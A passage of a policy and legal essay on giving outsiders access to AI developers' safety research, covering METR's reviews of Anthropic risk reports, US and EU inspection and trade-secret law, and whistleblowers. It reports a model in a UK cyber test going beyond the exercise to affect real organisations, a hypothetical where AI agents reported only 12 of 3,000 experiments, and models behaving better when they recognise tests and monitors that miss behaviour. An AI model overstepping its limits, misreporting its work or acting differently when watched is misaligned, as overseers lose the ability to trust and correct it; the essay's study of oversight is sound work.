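A company might still be unwise to break a promise to this administration. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which describes these events, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

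Anthropic went without its best products for 19 days, and the other signatories must have noticed, so they will probably all hire auditors. Government pressure is much less likely to make the audits thorough. Officials can easily see whether a company has an auditor, but they have published no standard for the work, so a company that wants a weak audit can buy one.

The pressure also concerns models more than research. Officials can test a model before its release, but that access doesn't entitle them to the developer's experiments. They could informally demand a safety study and hint at export controls if the company refused. Outsiders would struggle to find out about such a demand, since the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. Trump doesn't seem keen on close inspection. "It's very hard to have somebody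 to come out and get into these models," he told reporters after the signing.

So a leading US developer can't easily refuse to let the government test a new model, and the accord has made it awkward not to have an auditor. But the company can allow the testing and have an auditor without showing anyone its safety research.

### METR's October review

Some companies have shown their research to outsiders anyway. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, including a 186-page one in August 2026 that covered February to July. Among the main changes listed in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards that it had missed for eleven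 months.

The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and hardly counts as an outside reviewer.

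In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had cut from the public one. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

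Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This support is weaker than it appears. Limited ability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but that reason will no longer hold as models improve. And if the company's methods can't detect a higher risk, it could keep rating the risk as low after it has risen.

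Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since showing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But anyone who read only the public report would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

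For its research review, METR read only a summary report. It could judge whether the evidence in the report supported the report's claims, but it couldn't check whether the report described the experiments correctly.

Anthropic has shared more on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials. It also shared extra material for a review in March 2026, in which METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation.

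The February risk report, which contained the flawed survey, led to a correction. METR wrote a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### Closer access since October

Since 15 October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also gives them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in Japanese). Amodei had committed Anthropic to such an arrangement in September, comparing it to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks.

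In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

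His point about revocable authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The social ties are a reasonable worry, but METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked. It's harder to know whether friendship or the hope of being invited back has affected which questions METR asks.

A developer with no veto over the analysis can still have some control over the evidence. Anthropic described its heavy cuts to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts would most want to see that kind of evidence for themselves.

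Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also accepted outside review for METR's first Frontier Risk Report. METR tested their internal models, read the models' written reasoning and reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. When Anthropic investigated whether its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it had AI agents search for the relevant records. The company found three incidents in the roughly 141,000 transcripts they collected. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the agents had missed a set containing a fourth incident, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity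 incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan and found no new incident as serious.

This is the best real example so far of outside review exposing a gap in AI-produced research. Anthropic's own staff found the gap because they had to collect the records for someone else.

### What a legal right would add

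A legal right would mainly add access that the company can't withdraw or narrow. In 2025, METR saw only one internal report for its October review and far more material for its November assessment. Anthropic decided how much to share each time. With a legal right, the reviewer could choose which study to examine and ask for its underlying data. A law could also give officials the unredacted findings, as the July FRONTIER Act would.

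Such a right is less urgent for tests of finished models, which companies already allow quite often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards turned off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account in August. (The test also did some of the damage that safety testing is supposed to prevent, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on as standard.)

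A legal right to review wouldn't give reviewers a good method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, since methods aren't settled and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Models may also have learned in training to do well on the existing alignment tests. With more access, METR might have been able to check whether Anthropic ran those tests properly, but not whether they were the right tests.

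Compulsory review could also make companies less forthcoming. A company that has invited a reviewer has some reason to explain its work and admit doubts, whereas one forced to accept a reviewer may let its lawyers answer the questions. This drawback mostly applies to companies that already cooperate, since those that now share nothing would have to share something.

### Enforcing a public promise

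A company can often change a voluntary promise before it would have to break it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode, a critic of Anthropic's draft bill. Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He adds that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

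If a company breaks a promise that is still in force, the government could try to use consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often applied it to companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 the FTC accused Google of doing this when Google launched a social network called Buzz. The settlement required Google to accept independent privacy audits for 20 years. A broken promise about AI safety could in principle lead to compulsory outside review in the same way.

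The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It would have a good case against a company that advertised an independent safety audit that never took place, but a poor one over a missed deadline in the accord, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking a later order. It is also unclear whether the agency would want to act. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. State attorneys general have similar consumer laws, and California could use SB 53 if a company repeated the promise in its published framework.

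Investors may care more than consumers do. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and Anthropic has filed to become one. Shareholders who sue for fraud must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money as a result. The rule for share offerings is stricter, because a company can be liable for a misleading statement in its registration documents even if it made an honest mistake.

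A company can be liable for a misleading risk assessment even though the assessment is largely an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. One of the court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that told investors its models posed little risk might have to disclose that the main supporting study had serious gaps. Vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" would usually be too general to sue over.

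These lawsuits are a poor substitute for a right of review because they compensate investors without fixing the research. Federal law also normally bars shareholders from demanding internal documents while the company is asking the court to dismiss the case, so shareholders need good evidence before they sue. The threat of a lawsuit might still lead a company to check a study before describing it in a prospectus.

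### The test case

Suppose the company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments has signed the accord. Its new auditor could treat the agents' study as part of the internal controls and ask for every run. The company could refuse without breaking any published term of the accord. The executive order wouldn't help either, because the government's early access comes before a release and the company isn't planning one.

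A review like METR's in October would do somewhat better, because the reviewers would read the internal risk assessment and see that an important claim depended on 12 experiments and 20 transcripts. They could call that evidence inadequate without learning that the agents had run 2,988 more experiments.

Reviewers with the access METR has had since 15 October could look for the logs themselves, or they could just ask the company for all the experiments on the training method. An employee would then have to gather them and might notice that there were 3,000, much as Anthropic found its missing transcripts. The reviewers could then work out whether deception had fallen in most of the runs. If it hadn't, they could publish their view that the study was unreliable, although the company might redact the figures that proved it.

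## Trade secrets, confidentiality and limits on searches

METR can read Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic allows it. If a law gave an outsider the same access without the company's consent, the company could challenge the law in court. In the United States, it would probably argue that the review is an unreasonable search (Fourth Amendment), takes trade secrets without payment (Fifth Amendment) or forces the company to speak (First Amendment). The EU has its own rules on business secrets and inspections.

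### Inspections without a warrant

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety law could not authorise inspections of areas closed to the public without a warrant. The case began in 1975, when a federal safety inspector asked to look around such areas at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, and its owner refused because the inspector had no warrant.

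Under the ruling, an agency can still get an inspection warrant without evidence of a violation if it shows a judge that it chose the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria. An AI regulator could meet that standard with a plan to inspect every large frontier developer once a year.

Some industries get less protection because the government regulates them so closely that their owners can't expect much privacy. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the president of a stone quarry turned away a federal mine inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection law. The law required at least two visits a year to surface mines, and owners knew from its safety standards what inspectors would look for. If an owner refused entry, the inspector couldn't force his way in, because the government had to ask a court for an order.

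*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned this reasoning into a test. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars. The court held that officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant if three conditions hold:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation would not work without warrantless inspections.
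3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will take place and what they cover, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

A frontier AI law could easily meet the first condition, and careful drafting could meet the third. Showing that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry at all is harder. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and must follow many rules, because they pose no clear and significant risk to the public.

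A regulator's best reply comes from *Donovan*, where the court wrote that how long an industry has been regulated can't be decisive, because officials could then never inspect a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. This argument fits frontier AI better than hotels, since the state laws exist because a model might contribute to mass deaths. But those laws mostly require companies to publish and report, which is much less than the detailed supervision that mines receive. A court would probably reject the argument today, but might accept it if Congress required a licence for every frontier model.

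The second condition would still be hard to meet. Junkyard inspections need to be unannounced because a thief can strip a car overnight. A company could delete experiment logs even faster, but a law can require companies to keep them.

The Fourth Amendment may apply even when private auditors conduct the review. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways gave their staff under federal rules, though it upheld the tests. A developer could argue that an auditor required by law is likewise searching on the government's behalf.

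### Demanding the records

A regulator that wants to check a safety study mostly needs records. It can demand them without visiting the developer by issuing an administrative subpoena, a written order that does not require a judge's prior approval.

The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and then demanded reports showing that they had obeyed. The producers called this a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The Court required that the agency have authority for the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

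In *Patel*, the court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. Managers who refused could be jailed for up to six months, and the court held that they must first have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. It noted that an officer could serve a subpoena on the spot and, if necessary, guard the register until a judge ruled.

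For safety research, the procedure could be quite simple. The regulator would identify a study and demand its records. The company would hand them over or object, and if it objected, a judge would decide whether the demand satisfied *Morton Salt*. The July FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day could cost a company $30 million during a month of litigation, which might lead it to give up a good objection. Fines should therefore start only after the judge has ruled, unless the company is stalling.

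Demands for data can also be too broad. New York City once required home-rental platforms to hand over data on all their listings every month. A federal judge blocked the rule in *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. A law that made AI developers send the government all their experiment logs would be open to the same challenge. A request for all the runs behind one safety claim would be much easier to defend.

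Companies might try to keep studies confidential by having their lawyers commission them. Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), attorney-client privilege covers what staff tell a company's lawyers to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Privilege could therefore protect a lawyer's memo about a failed experiment, but generally not the experiment's ordinary logs.

### Trade secrets as property

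A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new training method would qualify, and the results of failed experiments might too, since a competitor who knew them could avoid repeating the experiments.

The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get approval for its pesticides. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Whether this took Monsanto's property depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each piece of data:

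- Before October 1972, the law had made no clear promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until September 1978, the law had let companies mark data as trade secrets and had promised to protect them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, an amended law had told companies how the agency would use and disclose their data. Monsanto had submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell.

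Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation. It couldn't stop the agency from using the data.

California and Illinois promise confidentiality for summaries of internal-use risk assessments. If either state later decided to publish summaries it already held, AI developers would be in much the same position as Monsanto in the middle period. A legislature that wants to publish safety data should say so before companies submit the data, and ideally before they run the experiments.

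Notice may not be enough if the company gets nothing in return. In 1996, Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowing the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The judges disagreed about the reasoning, but the lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered no special benefit in exchange for the lists, since the companies could already sell cigarettes there.

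In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court also refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit, contrasting raisins with dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that selling software is like selling raisins. The government could reasonably reply that a model that could help make a biological weapon is more like a dangerous pesticide. That argument would be stronger if the law required a licence, so the approval system in the MONITOR Act would give the government a better defence than a law that only required disclosure.

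Confidential submission avoids most of this dispute, because a secret can keep its commercial value when a regulator learns it, as long as competitors don't. A report from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about California's frontier AI law, SB 53. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that filing with regulators and allowing redactions reduce the risk of a takings claim, although they may make the law less transparent.

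A recent drug-pricing case gives regulators more freedom to disclose trade secrets, at least for now. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases and can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the industry's claim that every such publication would be an unconstitutional taking. The court weighed the companies' reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another point, agreed on this one because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception.

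The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its petition asks, among other questions, whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack reasonable expectations about their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). In June 2026 the court asked the federal government for its view, which usually means it is seriously considering a case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If it rules for the drug companies, publishing trade secrets could become expensive even when companies had clear notice.

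### Handing over records and publishing opinions

Under the First Amendment, judges apply different tests depending on what a law makes a company say. Strict scrutiny, the hardest to pass, requires a compelling reason and a law tightly fitted to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. Judges often apply a more lenient test when a business has to disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells.

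California's Assembly Bill 587 required social media companies to report to the state how their terms of service defined hate speech, disinformation and other disputed categories. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies reveal their opinions on controversial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* reproduces part of the decision.

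*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, looks more threatening to AI laws. California had required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children and to give the state those assessments on request. The state argued that the First Amendment didn't apply because the assessments were confidential. The court disagreed and again used strict scrutiny. On a broad reading, any law that makes a company write down its judgment of a product's dangers could face the same test.

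The Ninth Circuit gave a narrower reading in *Stolfi*. It said both earlier laws had forced companies to give subjective opinions on heated political questions, such as which online content harms children. Oregon's law required companies to report drug prices and costs, so it could survive intermediate scrutiny. The court also thought that reports to the government shouldn't automatically count as compelled speech, but it didn't settle the point because Oregon would win either way. Judge Bea would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement that companies explain their pricing.

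An AI company's experiment log already exists, and handing it over doesn't require the company to express a view. *Stolfi* cites a case from another appeals court, *United States v. Sindel* (1995), in which a lawyer objected to a tax form that asked for the names of clients who had paid in cash. The judges saw no general free-speech problem with giving the government facts it had asked for. A power to inspect the records behind a safety study is therefore much easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a duty to publish an essay about AI risk.

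Risk assessments fall somewhere in between. Whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent is a technical question about the developer's own product. Answering it takes judgment, but so does explaining why a drug company raised its prices. A law would be more vulnerable if it required developers to assess whether a model's political answers were harmful. The state laws avoid this problem because they address catastrophic risks, but copying the EU Code's category of harmful manipulation into an American statute would be riskier.

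Public disclosure rules may be harder to defend when a company uses a model only internally. Courts accept many disclosure rules because customers need facts about products they might buy, but customers can't buy an internal model. A court might therefore find that a rule requiring a developer to publish its assessment of such a model doesn't regulate commercial speech, and could apply strict scrutiny. The legality of a confidential demand for the underlying records doesn't depend on whether the speech is commercial.

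Who publishes the findings also matters. Illinois requires a company to put a redacted audit report and a summary on its own website. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court suggested that a state could publish charity fundraisers' financial filings itself instead of making the fundraisers recite the figures to donors. By the same logic, an agency could publish an auditor's criticisms under the auditor's name, so the company wouldn't have to present them as its own.

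### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first big test of these arguments for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether the developer bought it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. xAI published a limited summary the next day.

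Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he found xAI's complaint too abstract on trade secrets. The company argued that data sets could be secret and valuable, but it didn't allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which Sokhansanj thinks could make it harder for xAI to show that complying requires revealing trade secrets.

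The speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge treated the law as regulating commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point. More evidence could show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more disclosure than necessary.

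xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

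A narrow ruling for xAI might affect only AB 2013. A broad First Amendment ruling could also endanger the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the state to win. Another brief for the state argues that laws requiring disclosure of accurate facts about products deserve relaxed review, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page.

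A broad ruling seems much more likely to affect the documents that frontier developers must publish, such as their frameworks and transparency reports, than records that an inspector reads in confidence. A defeat for California could therefore push legislators towards inspection by regulators, which would check the research more thoroughly but tell the public less.

### Secrecy and inspections in the EU

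European law is more settled. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential.

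A developer can't use trade secrecy to refuse a valid request. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 leaves in place EU and national rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. Article 5 of the directive also protects some people who reveal secrets without permission, including those exercising freedom of expression or exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 of the AI Act recognises these exceptions.

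The AI Act doesn't empower the Commission to enter a developer's offices, but the Commission has been able to enter companies' offices in competition cases for decades. In 1987 its officials tried to inspect the German chemical company Hoechst, which they suspected of fixing plastics prices, and Hoechst turned them away. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice ruled that the right to privacy in the home didn't cover business premises. Companies were still protected from arbitrary or disproportionate searches, and if one resisted, the Commission had to work through national authorities and follow national procedures.

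The court modified this in *Roquette Frères* (2002), after the European Court of Human Rights had extended some protection of the home to business premises. The Commission wanted French help to inspect a company it suspected of price-fixing. The court ruled that a national judge may check that the evidence is serious enough and that the search isn't excessive, but may not demand the Commission's whole file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. The Commission must explain what it suspects, what it is looking for and how the company seems to be involved.

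Inspectors must also stay within the subject of their inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can inspect without a court's prior approval if judges can fully review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled two later inspections because the Commission had briefed its officials on a separate suspicion before the first one, and they found documents about it during that inspection.

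These cases suggest that courts would accept a power of entry for the AI Office, if the EU created one, when the Office used it for a defined inquiry. The Office would have to say, for example, that it suspected a company of hiding failed tests of a particular safeguard. A routine visit to see what researchers were doing would need a different legal basis. Most leading developers have their main laboratories in the United States, where the Commission has no power to enter them, so remote access like that in Article 92 will usually be more useful.

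### What stays secret, and from whom

The laws protect submitted material in different ways:

| | Protection | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests | Published frameworks and transparency reports |
| Illinois | Similar exemptions, plus full audit reports and auditors' working papers; only staff with a specific need may read reports on internal use | The same kinds of documents, plus a redacted audit report |
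| EU | Article 78; officials request only what they need and delete it afterwards | Published summaries, and possibly documents released on request |
| US federal agencies | The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information; officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison | Depends on the law under which the agency collected the material |

The California and Illinois exemptions are absolute for the material they cover, so nobody has to weigh the public interest in a particular study. California's dropped audit clause was just as strict, and the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection secured in 2025 would have exempted even the auditor's summary. Illinois's own annual reports, which start in 2029, will combine and anonymise information about safety incidents and may not reveal trade secrets.

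EU law leaves more room for disclosure. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Article 78 of the AI Act would make the Commission cautious about releasing AI research, but a scientist whose request is refused can at least appeal under the regulation.

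Secrecy prevents other scientists from checking the research. A regulator might have three people who understand studies of deception in AI models, and they could all miss a mistake that a graduate student elsewhere might find if the data were public. Outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator's reviewers are competent if they see only a sentence saying that the evidence was adequate.

In other industries, disclosure rules can fall between publication and complete secrecy. Since 1978, US pesticide law has let the public see much of the safety data that companies submit, but not their manufacturing processes. It also restricts access by foreign and multinational pesticide companies. The European Medicines Agency has released clinical study reports over companies' objections. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the release of a report on a muscular dystrophy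 drug and rejected a general presumption that such reports are confidential.

AI safety data is hard to publish. A study of a weapons filter may include dangerous answers, and a training method that reduces deception could help competitors train better models. The US Census Bureau's approach to confidential data might work here. Approved outside researchers analyse the data in secure facilities after swearing to protect it, and they can be imprisoned if they break that oath. Staff check the results before researchers can take them out. An AI regulator could give a few independent scientists each year similar access to repeat the analysis of a sample of studies.

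### Leaks and hacks

Developers have good reason to worry that secrets they share with a government will be stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' results before they were published, and traders used them to make millions of dollars. In 2020 hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, and some of the documents appeared online. An AI regulator would be at least as attractive a target, since both rival states and criminals would want its files.

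Staff who leave can also take secrets with them, and no rule can make them forget what they have read. People who understand frontier AI research move easily between government and industry, and an official who has reviewed the records of three developers' failed experiments would be valuable to a fourth developer.

Advocates of review can point out that regulators already keep many sensitive secrets. Drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports to Oregon by the end of 2023, according to the state agency's annual report, and the agency hadn't disclosed any of them. But that record covers only deliberate disclosure, not theft, and information about drug prices has little value to foreign intelligence services.

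A stronger reply is that reviewers rarely need to take the most dangerous material off the company's premises. They can read experiment logs on the company's systems, and they hardly ever need a copy of a model's parameters to check whether 12 reported runs were typical. If the regulator keeps only its notes and a few extracts, a thief who breaks into its systems gets much less. Illinois already lets developers insist on review at their premises.

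That arrangement gives the company more control over the evidence. The company could alter a record between visits or slow the work until the reviewer gives up. The regulator could store a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would reveal later changes without revealing the contents. It would also need the power to make the company provide adequate computers and search tools.

The security objection is a good argument against storing developers' data in a government repository, but a poor one against letting qualified people read the data where it is. The companies already give thousands of their own employees access to sensitive systems, and a handful of screened reviewers would probably add only a little risk.

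### A review power that could survive

A US law could give outsiders a strong right to examine safety research without depending on the most contested points above. In outline:

1. **Advance notice.** The law tells developers which research records to keep and who may see them. It applies to experiments that start after it takes effect, so nobody can claim that the government broke an earlier promise of secrecy.
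2. **A specific demand.** The regulator names a safety claim that the company relies on and asks for the existing records behind it, including failed and unreported runs. It doesn't have to suspect a violation.
3. **A chance to object.** The company has ten business days to take its objection to a judge. It must preserve everything meanwhile, and fines start only if it still refuses after losing.
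4. **Reading on site.** Reviewers work on the company's systems with proper tools and copy only what they need to support their findings. They can't work for a competitor for two years afterwards.
5. **Findings in the reviewers' own words.** The regulator gets the full findings and publishes a version without trade secrets or dangerous details. The company can propose cuts, but an official decides, and the company can ask a judge to stop the release of a genuine secret.
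6. **A warrant for emergencies.** If officials have reason to think that staff are destroying records, they can ask a judge for permission to enter and secure them.

The EU could adopt much the same procedure, with a written decision that defines the inquiry and full review by the courts.

The main weakness is delay, because a company with good lawyers could object to every demand, and a case that goes to appeal might outlast the model's useful life. Congress could set short deadlines for judges. It could also let a regulator restrict a model's use during a dispute, but only if the regulator can show a serious risk.

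If this law applied to the company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments, the regulator could read the risk assessment's claim about deception and demand the logs of every run of the training method. The company might object that the logs would reveal the method. Under *Morton Salt*, the judge would ask whether the logs are relevant. They clearly are, because nobody can tell whether the 12 runs were typical without the other 2,988. The judge might let the company hide parts of the training code that don't affect the answer.

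The reviewers would then read the logs at the company. If deception hadn't fallen in most runs, the regulator could publish that finding and the number of missing experiments without explaining how the method works. Competitors would learn that an attempt to reduce deception had mostly failed. That information has some commercial value, but a court would probably consider the loss small compared with the public's interest in knowing that the company's safety claim was wrong.

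## Whistleblowers as a source of evidence on safety research

A regulator that can demand a developer's records still has to know which ones to ask for, and the developer's employees are the people most likely to know. California and Illinois protect some employees who report dangers from frontier models, and EU law covers a wider group. But these laws cover reports of dangers and broken rules, so they often don't cover a report that a study was badly designed.

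### What an insider can reveal

A compliance auditor would pass the chemical-weapons filter study from the first section, but an engineer on the team would know that colleagues had tuned the filter on the test questions. That engineer could tell officials in one email which study to examine, what is wrong with it and which files would prove it. Staff also know things that nobody wrote down, for instance that the team changed its scoring rule after seeing the first results.

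Something similar happened at Theranos, a company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. A state inspector who visited in 2013 didn't see the part of the laboratory that held the company's own devices. In 2015 a former laboratory employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal regulator about failed quality checks and discarded data. Inspectors arrived within weeks, and the regulator concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy.

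An insider can also show what managers knew. The good-faith exception to the state bans on false statements is much harder to use if an email shows that a researcher had pointed out the flaw.

Insiders can be wrong. They may know only part of a project or resent a manager who rejected their work, so officials should use a tip mainly to decide which records to demand.

### Who can report what in California

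SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code that protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear whether this definition includes anyone who works on information security or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests models for deception should qualify, but an engineer who maintains the experiment logs might not.

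A covered employee can report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger clause is hard to use because a catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person.

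Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that covers all industries. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague who can investigate. SB 53 created new violations to report, such as misleading statements about risk and a company's failure to follow its own framework. An accountant, for example, is protected when reporting one of these violations, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

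Neither set of rules protects contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. A court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period as an employee. Outside evaluators such as METR get no protection either, even if they help with a government investigation.

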